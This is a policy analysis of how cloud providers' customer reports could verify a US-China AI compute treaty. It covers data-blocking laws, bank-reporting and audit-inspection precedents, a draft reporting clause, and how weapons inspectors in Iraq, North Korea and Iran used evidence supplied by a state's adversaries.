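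The larger problem is that each country's own companies would write these reports. Chinese companies would report 75 units of Chinese use, and American companies would report 999.5 units of American use. If Beijing wanted to hide a training run on Alibaba's chips, it could tell Alibaba and the customer to submit matching figures. China would suspect the same of Microsoft and OpenAI. American companies would still report on 10 percent of Chinese compute, and Chinese companies on 0.05 percent of American compute.

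Such reports would therefore work mostly as a very detailed state declaration. The detail would make false entries harder to keep consistent and help inspectors choose which buildings to check. But without inspectors, universal reporting would give each side a much longer list of claims to take on trust.

Providers in other countries would be the most credible reporters in the example, since they answer to neither rival, at least in principle. But all 15 units they rent out go to Chinese companies, so bringing these providers into the treaty would raise outside coverage of China from 10 percent to 25 percent without raising coverage of the United States. Chinese negotiators might find the evidence more acceptable but consider the treaty a worse deal because of this imbalance.

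### Early effects of the November rule

The American rule on remote access could either destroy much of this evidence or add to it, and the early signs mostly suggest there will be less. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled by December 5, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease on B300 chips in Indonesia, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration") (2026). Jeong reports that DAMAC, an Emirati company that had supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing, dropped a land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

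Some of the spending is moving to domestic suppliers, where no foreign provider can see it. Tencent may shift up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals this way, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). But Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, and the companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they decide how much to move.

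Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad has been a growing source of evidence, but it may be disappearing. The Institute for Progress projected that, if earlier trends had continued, Chinese companies would have had 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Of these, 2.8 million would have been abroad, raising the rented share to nearly a third.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may come to train their models in China and use overseas data centers to run the finished ones. Foreign providers would then have records of chatbots answering questions, but they would know nothing about the chips used for training, the work that a treaty would most likely limit.

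Customers would find it harder to move to a foreign provider that the rule doesn't cover, because it applies wherever the restricted chips are. A provider could avoid the rule by using Chinese chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Customers are more likely to rent less than the threshold or hide their Chinese parent companies, and either would make the remaining records less informative.

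On the other hand, Washington could learn from license applications about providers whose files it could not previously demand. In the invented example, American officials could already get records on the 10 units that Chinese companies rented from American providers, but had little access to records on the other 15. Under the rule, a Japanese or Malaysian provider that wants to keep a large Chinese customer must also apply for a license. If 40 percent of the 25 rented units continued under license, Washington would know about 10 units, as many as before, and it would know about more if a larger share continued. But applications describe planned use, so officials would also need to require later reports of actual use as a condition of the license.

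Licensing might also make the records easier to count. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several data centers to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A provider that did so could report the total chips and hours for that part of its business without opening its other customers' files. The total would leave out any Chinese company that had hidden its parent.

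## Whether a treaty could oblige Chinese, European and Gulf providers to report

Treaties bind governments, not companies, so if China and the United States agreed that cloud companies must report their large customers, Alibaba would not have to report until Beijing passed a law or issued an order requiring it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Beijing could not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so, but nobody outside China could fine Alibaba for not reporting.

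China already makes companies file reports that go to an international body under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires each member to pass laws, with criminal penalties, that bind everyone on its territory. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts declare them to a national authority, which sends the figures to the treaty organization in The Hague. The organization uses those declarations to choose which industrial plants to inspect, including plants in China. A cloud company's reports would differ in that they would name its customers rather than list tonnes of chemicals.

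### Three routes for the data

A provider could report to its own government, which would pass the report to the rival government or to an international body. The provider could also report directly to that body.

Exchange between governments is the easiest to set up because it needs no new institution. But Washington would receive only what Beijing had read and approved, and the other members of the treaty would receive nothing. Each government could also immediately use the other's reports in its own licensing decisions.

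An international body could limit who saw the reports. It could also combine them, which would expose customers that split their work among several providers. But each provider's home government would still handle the reports first and could change them.

Direct reporting would stop Washington from choosing which American records to pass on, but Beijing could still tell Alibaba what to write.

As a simple compromise, the provider could send the same report to its government and to the body at the same time. The government could then dispute an entry but not secretly change it. This would cost little more than either kind of reporting alone.

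### China's blocking laws

China has several blocking laws, which forbid companies to hand data to foreign authorities without approval or a treaty basis. The best known is Article 36 of its Data Security Law, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) gives in English. It says that Chinese authorities handle data requests from foreign courts and law enforcement under treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Companies may not give these foreign bodies any data stored in mainland China unless the Chinese authorities approve.

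This ban would apply to an American subpoena for Alibaba's files in Hangzhou, but it might not apply to a treaty report, because Alibaba would be reporting to its own government or an international body rather than to a foreign country's court or police. Even if the ban is read more broadly, the article names treaties as a proper basis for handing over data. The article also doesn't cover files that Alibaba's overseas businesses keep in Singapore or Malaysia.

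If a company breaks Article 36, the authorities can suspend its business or revoke its license, which no large cloud company would risk. The fines are small for a hyperscaler, at up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. Even the larger fine is less than a tenth of the price of the Malaysian rental.

Other Chinese rules could cause more trouble for a treaty. The Data Security Law has separate controls on exporting "important data" and stricter ones for "core" data on national security, and officials could plausibly assign a list of who is training large models to either category. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law is almost identical to Article 36 of the Data Security Law. A report that named only companies would contain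 little personal information, so its drafters could largely avoid Article 41. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, would be harder to avoid because it covers defense, the economy, and science and technology, and officials decide what counts as a secret. Beijing could join a reporting treaty and then classify the identities of the customers other members most wanted to know about.

In April 2026 China added State Council Decree 835, which targets what it considers the improper application of foreign laws outside the countries that made them. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* includes an unofficial translation. The justice ministry weighs whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. Once the ministry declares a measure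 improper, nobody may carry it out or help carry it out, though Chinese companies can apply for permission.

The ministry has used the decree twice, both times against European demands for company information. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* describes a May ruling on an EU subsidy investigation of the security-scanner maker Nuctech and an August ruling on a similar investigation of the retailer JD.com. In August the ministry objected that European officials were demanding extensive and unnecessary information about business inside China, but it did not specify which information it meant or dispute the EU's right to investigate. Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026) infer in *China*, a note from the law firm Linklaters, that other foreign regulators also risk countermeasures if they seek documents in China without a genuine jurisdictional link. The commerce ministry has since used separate powers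 to issue its first blocking order against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

A treaty would fare better than a questionnaire sent to Alibaba by an American official. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes the decree's targets as measures that violate international law, and a duty that China had accepted by treaty would hardly qualify. But the ministry has wide discretion, and CMS knows of no public example of a company getting permission to comply with a measure that China had declared improper. If relations worsened, Beijing could claim that a particular request went beyond the treaty. Negotiators could reduce that risk by listing in the treaty every item that providers must report, so that nobody had to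 argue about what information was necessary.

### European and American law

The EU's exceptions for treaties are more explicit. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court or agency can enforce an order for personal data only under an international agreement, although the regulation also allows data transfers on other grounds. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, sets a similar rule for non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. The article's text, reproduced in Prighter's *International governmental access and transfer*, gives a mutual legal assistance treaty as an example of such an agreement. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *International governmental access to data* that access is always legitimate if such a treaty allows it.

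According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Data Act's rules on foreign government access do not restrict exchanges between companies. So a European provider could probably give its customer list to an American chip exporter, which could pass it to the US government. The January 2026 licensing policy already uses this channel for Chinese buyers. The Data Act may therefore protect European records less well against a request from a supplier of scarce chips than against an order from a foreign court.

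The EU's harder problem is deciding who can sign. It adopted the Data Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it regulate the internal market (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023). It could probably use the same power to make cloud companies report. But its founding treaties leave national security to each member state and let members withhold information they consider essential to their security. The EU and its 27 members would therefore probably have to join the treaty together.

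Europe has a similar arrangement for nuclear material. Nuclear operators report their holdings to the European Commission, which passes the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Commission's own checks do not extend to material meant for defense. If a compute treaty followed that pattern, it would not cover a French military laboratory renting from a French cloud company.

American law also limits what providers can disclose, but it places few limits on billing records. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from giving a customer's stored content to foreign governments, but it lets them disclose other customer records to anyone except American government agencies. A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China but exempts transfers that an international agreement requires.

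Chinese, European and American blocking laws mainly obstruct foreign governments that act alone. Governments that wanted a reporting treaty could remove most of these obstacles. They would probably insist on keeping exceptions for secrecy and national security, which could keep the most useful entries out of the reports.

### State-owned providers in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would face even fewer legal obstacles. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law allows transfers abroad to fulfill an agreement the kingdom has joined, as long as they do not harm national security. The UAE's federal data law allows transfers for international judicial cooperation and does not apply to government data. Neither law has a provision quite like China's Article 36.

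The Saudi and Emirati governments could also instruct their main AI providers as owners or through people close to the ruler. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, in 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the leading Emirati AI company.

Both companies must already report to Washington. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Unlike a treaty's reporting format, which would be public, the department's forms are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they list customers, chips or both.

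### What banks report about foreigners

Governments already run a worldwide system in which companies report their foreign customers. It began with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which the US Congress passed in 2010. The act requires foreign banks to report their American customers to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, payers must withhold 30 percent of certain payments to it from American sources.

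Secrecy and data protection laws at home barred many banks from complying, so Washington made agreements with their governments. Under the usual version, a German bank, for example, reports to the German tax office, which sends the data to the United States. Under the other, which Japan chose, banks report directly to the American tax authority. More than 100 jurisdictions accepted one version or the other. Still, Belgium's data protection authority found in 2023 that the transfers violated the GDPR, and reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after a court annulled its first decision.

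The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014 so that other governments could exchange similar data with one another. More than 100 jurisdictions now do so every year. China signed up in 2015 and began exchanging data in 2018, but the United States never joined.

| Information about a foreign customer | Partner sends to the US under FATCA | US sends to partner under a reciprocal FATCA agreement | Members send under the Common Reporting Standard |
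|---|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account balance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interest | Yes | Yes, on individuals' bank deposits | Yes |
| Proceeds from selling investments | Yes | No | Yes |
| People who control a shell company | Yes, if they are American | No | Yes |

The United States gives less information than it receives, even under the FATCA agreements it calls reciprocal. It promised in them to pursue equal exchange, but Congress has not passed the necessary law. In March 2025 the Treasury also exempted American companies from a separate duty to report their owners to the US government. If a compute treaty had the same imbalance, Beijing would have to report the shell company, its parent and the number of chips, while Washington would report only the shell company's name and what it had paid. China has already negotiated terms of this kind. It reached a reciprocal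 FATCA agreement with Washington "in substance" in 2014, but the two governments do not appear to have signed it.

China's participation in the Common Reporting Standard shows that it can accept automatic reports from companies on a common form. But under that standard, tax authorities mostly receive information about their own residents. When a Singapore bank reports a Shanghai resident's account, the information goes to China, which wants to tax that person. A compute treaty would send information about a Hangzhou company to China's rivals, so China would have much less reason to welcome it.

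Under the tax rules, a bank's branch reports to the tax office of the country it is in, even if the bank is American. The same principle would help a compute treaty a great deal. The American provider in the Malaysian case would report to the Malaysian government. The US government could still demand its own copy, but the treaty body would not have to rely on data that the US government had compelled.

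### The fight over Chinese audit papers

American inspectors have also sought, and eventually gained, access to documents in China that Beijing considered sensitive. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. Most countries allowed the inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) recounts that China's securities regulator restricted access in 2009, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began pilot inspections in 2016, but the PCAOB judged the access insufficient.

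China's securities regulator said in 2020 that it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China Urges Frank Dialogue on Cross-Border Audit Reviews* (2020). The dispute was largely about who would control the inspections.

Congress then made it harder for China to refuse by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was obstructing its inspections, which started the three-year count. The two governments signed an agreement in August 2022.

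American and Chinese regulators described their 2022 audit agreement quite differently. According to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the Americans could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting China, see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and interview everyone involved. In CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), a Chinese official stressed that the two sides would coordinate inspection plans in advance, that the Americans would get documents through Chinese regulators, and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Nobody published the agreement's text, reportedly at China's request.

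Both accounts can be accurate. The PCAOB could choose an audit on its own and then work out with Chinese officials when and how to see the papers, and it did get them. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* adds that the agreement allowed no redactions but provided for "view only" review of restricted data, such as personal information.

The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting that China had complied. Its December *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and inspected eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The staff deliberately chose types of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. Chinese authorities gave the inspectors everything they asked for on time and arranged the witnesses. Nicodemus reports that the PCAOB found unacceptable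 rates of deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Prentice and Price, writing for Reuters, report that the auditors had not obtained enough evidence to support the companies' financial statements. If Chinese officials curated the papers to make the auditors look good, they still left enough for the PCAOB to find these deficiencies.

The access has lasted four years so far. In 2023 the PCAOB announced $7.9 million in fines against PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms, a smaller Chinese auditor and four of its staff. It has since published reports, dated December 2025, on another mainland firm and another Hong Kong firm. In October 2026 its chairman watched inspections in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He also met China's top securities regulator, and Yicai's *证监会主席吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯* (2026) reports that they discussed continuing the cooperation.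 But China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) notes that Washington is scrutinizing the agreement more closely, so its future is uncertain.

Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, attributed the success to the leverage that Congress had created, while a Chinese securities official, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, attributed it to mutual respect and pragmatism. The timing supports Williams's explanation, since China had refused full access for more than a decade and granted it within two years of the delisting law. But the Americans also let Chinese regulators handle the documents and sit in on interviews, and China might well have refused without those concessions.

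China officially describes the audit agreement as equivalent, because each side can inspect the other's audit firms. But hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China, so this formally reciprocal agreement gives China little to inspect and almost no information. China accepted that imbalance to keep its companies' access to American investors, and it might accept a similar one over compute in return for chips.

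Companies could also escape the audit inspections by delisting. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. If a reporting treaty covered only American providers, customers could similarly escape it by switching to other providers.

### A draft clause

A symmetric reporting duty might read roughly as follows. An H100-hour is one hour's use of an Nvidia H100, or the equivalent on other chips, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

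1. Each party shall require every company that controls at least 500 H100-equivalents on its territory to report each customer that used more than 1 million H100-hours in any 90 days. The company shall report its own use on the same terms.
2. The report shall give the customer's name, its ultimate parent company and that parent's country, the chips and hours used, the site, the largest number of chips linked on one network, and whether the customer resells computing. It shall not include code, data, prices or employees' names.
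3. The company shall report every three months, sending the same file at the same time to the treaty body and to the government of the country where the chips are.
4. A party may withhold a customer's name for national security reasons, but it shall still report the chips and hours and let the body's inspectors read the name on site.
5. Each party shall change any law that would prevent these reports. It shall not use the reports in licensing decisions or punish a company for filing them.
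6. If a company does not report, its host government shall obtain the report within 30 days. Otherwise the body shall count the company's full capacity against that country's compute allowance, and other parties may stop supplying the country with AI chips.

The numbers are only examples, but they have to be consistent. Five hundred H100s running nonstop for 90 days deliver 1.08 million H100-hours, so a provider small enough to be exempt could hardly serve a customer large enough to be reported. The thousand chips in the Malaysian case would deliver twice the customer threshold. Counting over any 90 days matters because that rental began in March. If the clause used calendar quarters, the first quarter would include only one month of the rental, or 744,000 hours, which would fall below the threshold.

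A customer could still stay below the threshold by splitting its work among providers. At 40 percent of peak speed, a million H100-hours yield about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. To reach 10²⁶ operations in six months unreported, the customer would need about 35 providers and would somehow have to train one model across all of them. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the customer could reach it unreported with a single provider, so negotiators would have to lower the threshold along with the limit.

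Leaving out employees' names would avoid most conflicts with Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law and Article 48 of the EU's GDPR. The rule on withheld customer names is based on the audit agreement's "view only" procedure. Both governments would use it. The American military, for example, buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A treaty might therefore need to cap the share of compute that each government could report this way.

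The penalties for refusing to report would fall less evenly than the duty itself. Losing chip imports would hurt China or the UAE much more than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China could threaten to withhold rare earths, but a treaty that relied on that threat would risk a trade war. It would be safer for the other parties to stop sharing their own reports with a government that refused to file. A treaty that set national allowances could also count a non-reporting provider's full capacity against its country's allowance, which would work equally on both rivals.

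### Who would gain and who would lose

A treaty would give the United States regular reports on computing inside China, where American providers see very little. In return, American companies would have to file far more reports than anyone else, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Google, Microsoft and their AI partners would show a treaty body, and perhaps Beijing, how much computing each developer was using. Congress would probably have to write that duty into law, and its record on FATCA suggests it would rather receive such data than provide it.

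China would get its first systematic view of American developers' computing, but would give up much of its secrecy about its own. Smuggled chips may make up about a sixth of China's compute. Chinese companies would have to either report them, which would give the American government evidence of smuggling, or file false reports. The treaty could let providers report total computing power without chip models, but inspectors would then find it harder to check a report against a building's electricity bill.

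The EU would probably gain, since it has relatively little AI compute to report and would learn a lot about the two countries that have the most. Malaysia and Singapore would become more important because their governments would receive reports on both American and Chinese companies, but they would have to police data centers they have worked hard to attract. Some customers might leave for countries outside the treaty.

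For the Gulf states, regular reporting could make it easier to keep getting American chips, but they would lose some freedom to serve both rivals quietly. Such business exists; the Emirati company DAMAC, for example, supplied Alibaba.

Beijing would have reason to doubt what Gulf providers reported about Chinese customers. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. G42 needs American licenses to get more chips, and it already reports to the agency that grants them. Even if Abu Dhabi sent its treaty reports directly to an international body, G42 would be unlikely to contradict what it had told Washington.

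Yet Gulf records could also give Beijing useful information about American AI developers. In 2025 OpenAI announced a large computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. If the duty to report depended on a data center's location, the UAE would receive reports on OpenAI's use of that site. Beijing would probably believe a report that OpenAI had exceeded a limit, because G42 would have risked its own chip supply by filing it.

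## How inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran used evidence from a state's adversaries

Weapons inspectors have several times had to judge a country on evidence from its enemies. None of it was cloud data, but the foreign companies' sales records that UN inspectors used in Iraq in the 1990s were fairly similar. Some of those records reportedly reached the inspectors through Israel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, used American satellite images of North Korea in 1993 and later relied on several governments' intelligence about Iran.

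### Iraq's missing growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq had to declare them all, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to verify the declarations. Iraq declared almost nothing about biological weapons. In March 1995 it still claimed that ten people had done some defensive research and then stopped.

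UNSCOM's main method was the material balance. For each kind of weapon, the inspectors compared what Iraq had imported or made with what it had used or destroyed (United Nations, 1996). In autumn 1994 they tried this on equipment and on growth media, the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*.

Iraq imported far more growth media than its hospitals needed. According to UNSCOM's April 1995 report (United Nations, 1995), an Iraqi purchasing agency bought nearly 39 tons in 1988 alone. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year in total. At that rate the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years. Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, and the other 17 tons were missing.

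Iraq claimed that someone had ordered too much growth media by mistake. It said the missing media had gone to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the war along with the paperwork. UNSCOM found many problems with this story. Hospitals buy growth media in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils soon after opening, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most. By Iraq's account, the only hospitals that received any were in regions where riots later broke out, and nobody resupplied them afterward, although tons of the same product were available. Iraq produced delivery documents but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

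But the growth media couldn't show what Iraq had grown. Wright (1995) reported in February of that year that UN officials believed Iraq had hidden a program to develop cholera, tuberculosis and plague. Iraq later declared that it had produced anthrax, botulinum toxin and some other agents, but none of those three. By April UNSCOM had a better idea of what Iraq had grown, because the types of media suited anthrax and botulinum. The quantities had been enough to cause alarm months earlier, much as chip-hours might reveal a large computation but not its purpose.

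### How the sales records reached the inspectors

Accounts differ on where UNSCOM got its figures. JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that UNSCOM wrote to a few governments in December 1994 to ask about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel provided copies of records showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s.

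*Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, gives a different account. In it, inspectors identified the supplier from original packaging they found in Iraq, and the supplier told them the types and quantities it had sold. The history doesn't mention Israel, but this is weak evidence against an Israeli role, because UNMOVIC deliberately left out the names of supplier countries and companies. It also acknowledges that some governments passed on what they had learned about Iraq's foreign purchases.

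Both accounts could be true. Israel's documents would have covered only about a quarter of the 39 tons, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* names a second supplier, Fluka Chemie of Switzerland. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), by a former UNSCOM inspector, says that UNSCOM learned the total from Western suppliers. The Israeli documents probably helped start or confirm the inquiry, while the companies supplied most of the proof.

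The Israeli copies had a poor chain of custody. Oxoid made the original records, Israeli intelligence obtained copies by some route that JTA does not explain, and Israel, which Iraq had attacked with missiles in 1991, gave them to the UN. Iraq could reasonably have objected to everything after the first step. But Oxoid still knew about the sales, and the drums were still in Iraqi storerooms. Ewen Buchanan of the UN's inspection office told the Los Angeles Times that inspectors often questioned suppliers about what they had sold and to whom, then cross-checked the answers. When the original supplier confirms a sale, it matters much less who first reported it. In the Malaysian case, an international body could similarly ask the American provider for the invoice instead of relying on Washington's copy.

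Inspectors protected the companies that helped them. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, decided not to name Iraq's suppliers in public, and Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said that inspectors who did so would "never get another foreign supplier to give them any information". The British government was discreet too. When a member of parliament asked in April 1995 which Western companies had supplied materials for Iraq's biological weapons, a minister replied that the government did not usually comment in detail on what UNSCOM told it about companies (Hansard 1995). Cloud companies would presumably want similar protection, especially if they still wanted Chinese customers. But secrecy also makes it harder for other countries to judge whether the evidence is sound.

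In January 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraqi purchases, according to a report circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999*.

### Questions, denials and a confession

UNSCOM put its findings to Iraq in February 1995, after interviewing more than 50 Iraqis, and Iraq denied everything. By then the inspectors had privately reached the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had made biological weapons, according to a later UNSCOM report that FAS quotes. Their public report in April was more cautious, concluding that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and used some of those materials.

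On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological weapons program and produced large quantities of two agents. It still denied having put them into weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (October 1995) describes what led to the admission, and evidence was only part of it. Iraq wanted the Security Council to end the trade embargo. In May it had offered to address the biological question in late June if inspectors would declare its other weapons files closed. UNSCOM did not go that far, but it reported in June that it had achieved most of what the Council required on chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said the report was positive enough for Iraq to go ahead. If there had been no embargo, Iraq might have kept denying that the 17 tons meant anything.

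Iraq also seems to have shaped its confession to fit the evidence. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its July figures for agent production to account for the missing media. According to Tucker, the Iraqis habitually tried to find out what the inspectors knew and admitted only that. UNSCOM therefore began to withhold some of its information. This sometimes worked very well, because Iraqi officials who didn't know what the inspectors had would name suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. But withholding evidence is hard to reconcile with a fair procedure, because an honest state needs to see the evidence to answer it, even though showing it would help a dishonest state lie more convincingly.

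The sales records had helped to expose Iraq's production of biological agents, but not the weapons it had filled with them. Those came to light after Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan on August 7. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and on August 20 UNSCOM took possession of a large cache of documents.

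The evidence about Iraq's growth media was effective partly because growth media is a physical product. Inspectors could weigh the 22 tons, read the labels, and check every Iraqi explanation against purchase orders, hospital budgets and delivery papers. Computing leaves much less behind. The nearest equivalent would be the customer's contract and bank transfers, which would show only that the customer rented computing capacity.

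Inspectors also treated outside evidence as a reason to inspect a site, which protected them from making false accusations. In July 1991, the United States told UNSCOM that satellite images showed undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base. A team went there within 48 hours and found decoys.

The material balance caused trouble later because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons and documents in 1991 and could never fully account for what it had made. In late 2002, American and UN analysts still treated the missing growth media as evidence against it. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of biological weapons. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes proving a negative as "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Similarly, a cloud customer that had deleted its logs might be unable to explain half of its chip-hours even if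 it had never trained a forbidden model.

The inspectors' lack of independence was another weakness. National governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq, and that December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC acknowledged a strong perception that UNSCOM had been under American influence, and put most of its own inspectors on UN contracts. Similarly, China would have good reason to ask who employed the analysts reading American cloud records, as well as who had supplied the records.

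### Resolution 1051 and reporting from both sides

In March 1996 the Security Council unanimously created a system that depended less on tips. Under Resolution 1051, Iraq and the governments of its suppliers each had to notify a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA before a shipment of listed goods. Inspectors could compare the two reports of a sale with each other and with the declarations that Iraq made every six months. They could also inspect the goods at the border, in the warehouse and at their final destination. The unit didn't approve or refuse exports.

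The British government's answer to a parliamentary question in Hansard (1998) lists nine licenses to export growth media to Iraq after the system took effect in October 1996, with the date, quantity, approximate value and stated use of each. The largest, from July 1997, was for 1,670.7 kilograms for hospital laboratories. That was more than eight times what Iraq had said its hospitals used in a year, but this time the UN knew in advance and had approved the sale. The license expired before anyone shipped the goods, so Britain issued a new one in December. An inspector who counted licenses instead of deliveries would have counted the same 1.7 tons twice. Anyone who used American license applications to estimate China's computing power could make the same mistake.

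The Resolution 1051 system worked fairly well while inspectors were in Iraq. UNMOVIC reports no evidence that Iraq tried to use its declared imports for banned weapons between 1996 and 1998. But inspectors found that some Iraqi facilities had obtained listed goods that nobody had reported. The Iraqis said they had bought them on the "local market", from private traders inside the country. Cloud customers could create a similar reporting gap by buying computing from a reseller.

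After the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, supplier governments kept sending notifications. Iraq stopped sending its own but continued to prepare them, and handed them over in 2002. Meanwhile, it imported at least 380 missile engines through a chain of trading companies. The system could lose the inspectors and one side's reports at the same time, and the remaining reports covered only sales that exporters were willing to disclose.

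For cloud computing, the equivalent would be for the provider and the customer to report each rental separately. If the American provider reported 2.16 million chip-hours for the Malaysian rental and the Chinese customer reported 1.4 million, a treaty body could ask about the difference before any government had accused another. China accepted this kind of double reporting in principle, at least for another country, when it voted for Resolution 1051.

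### American satellite images of North Korea

The IAEA's founding statute invites member states to give the agency any information they think would help it. The agency's inspectors call this third-party information, meaning that it comes from neither the inspected state nor their own work. They made little use of it until 1991, when the discovery of a large nuclear program that Iraq had hidden from them showed how much they could miss by visiting only declared sites. In February 1992, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites.

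In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the site, and laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had carried out several operations over about three years. It might therefore have had more plutonium than it had declared.

American satellite images showed two sites near the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold nuclear waste, one of which North Korea had apparently tried to hide. Analysis of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had made. On February 22, 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency showed the images to its Board in a closed session, and the Board then called on North Korea to let inspectors into both sites.

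North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and objecting that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile country. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. On April 1 the Board voted 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the Security Council, with China and Libya against. China then abstained in May when the Security Council urged North Korea to comply. A deal with Washington the next year froze the main facilities, but the special inspection never took place.

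The International Atomic Energy Agency's suspicion of North Korea came from its own samples, and American satellite images only helped it decide where to look. This weakened North Korea's complaint about the source of the images. But the images still gave North Korea a political argument for refusing an inspection that might have incriminated it, and nobody could force it to open the sites. An American cloud record could likewise help a treaty body decide where to look if the body already had some evidence of its own, such as a mismatch between a country's declared chips and its electricity use.

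### Documents about Iran

The evidence on Iran was harder to check because much of it was paperwork about things Iran had allegedly done years before. In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents, reportedly from a laptop, that described work on explosives, on processing uranium and on fitting what looked like a nuclear payload into a missile. Other governments later gave the agency their own material.

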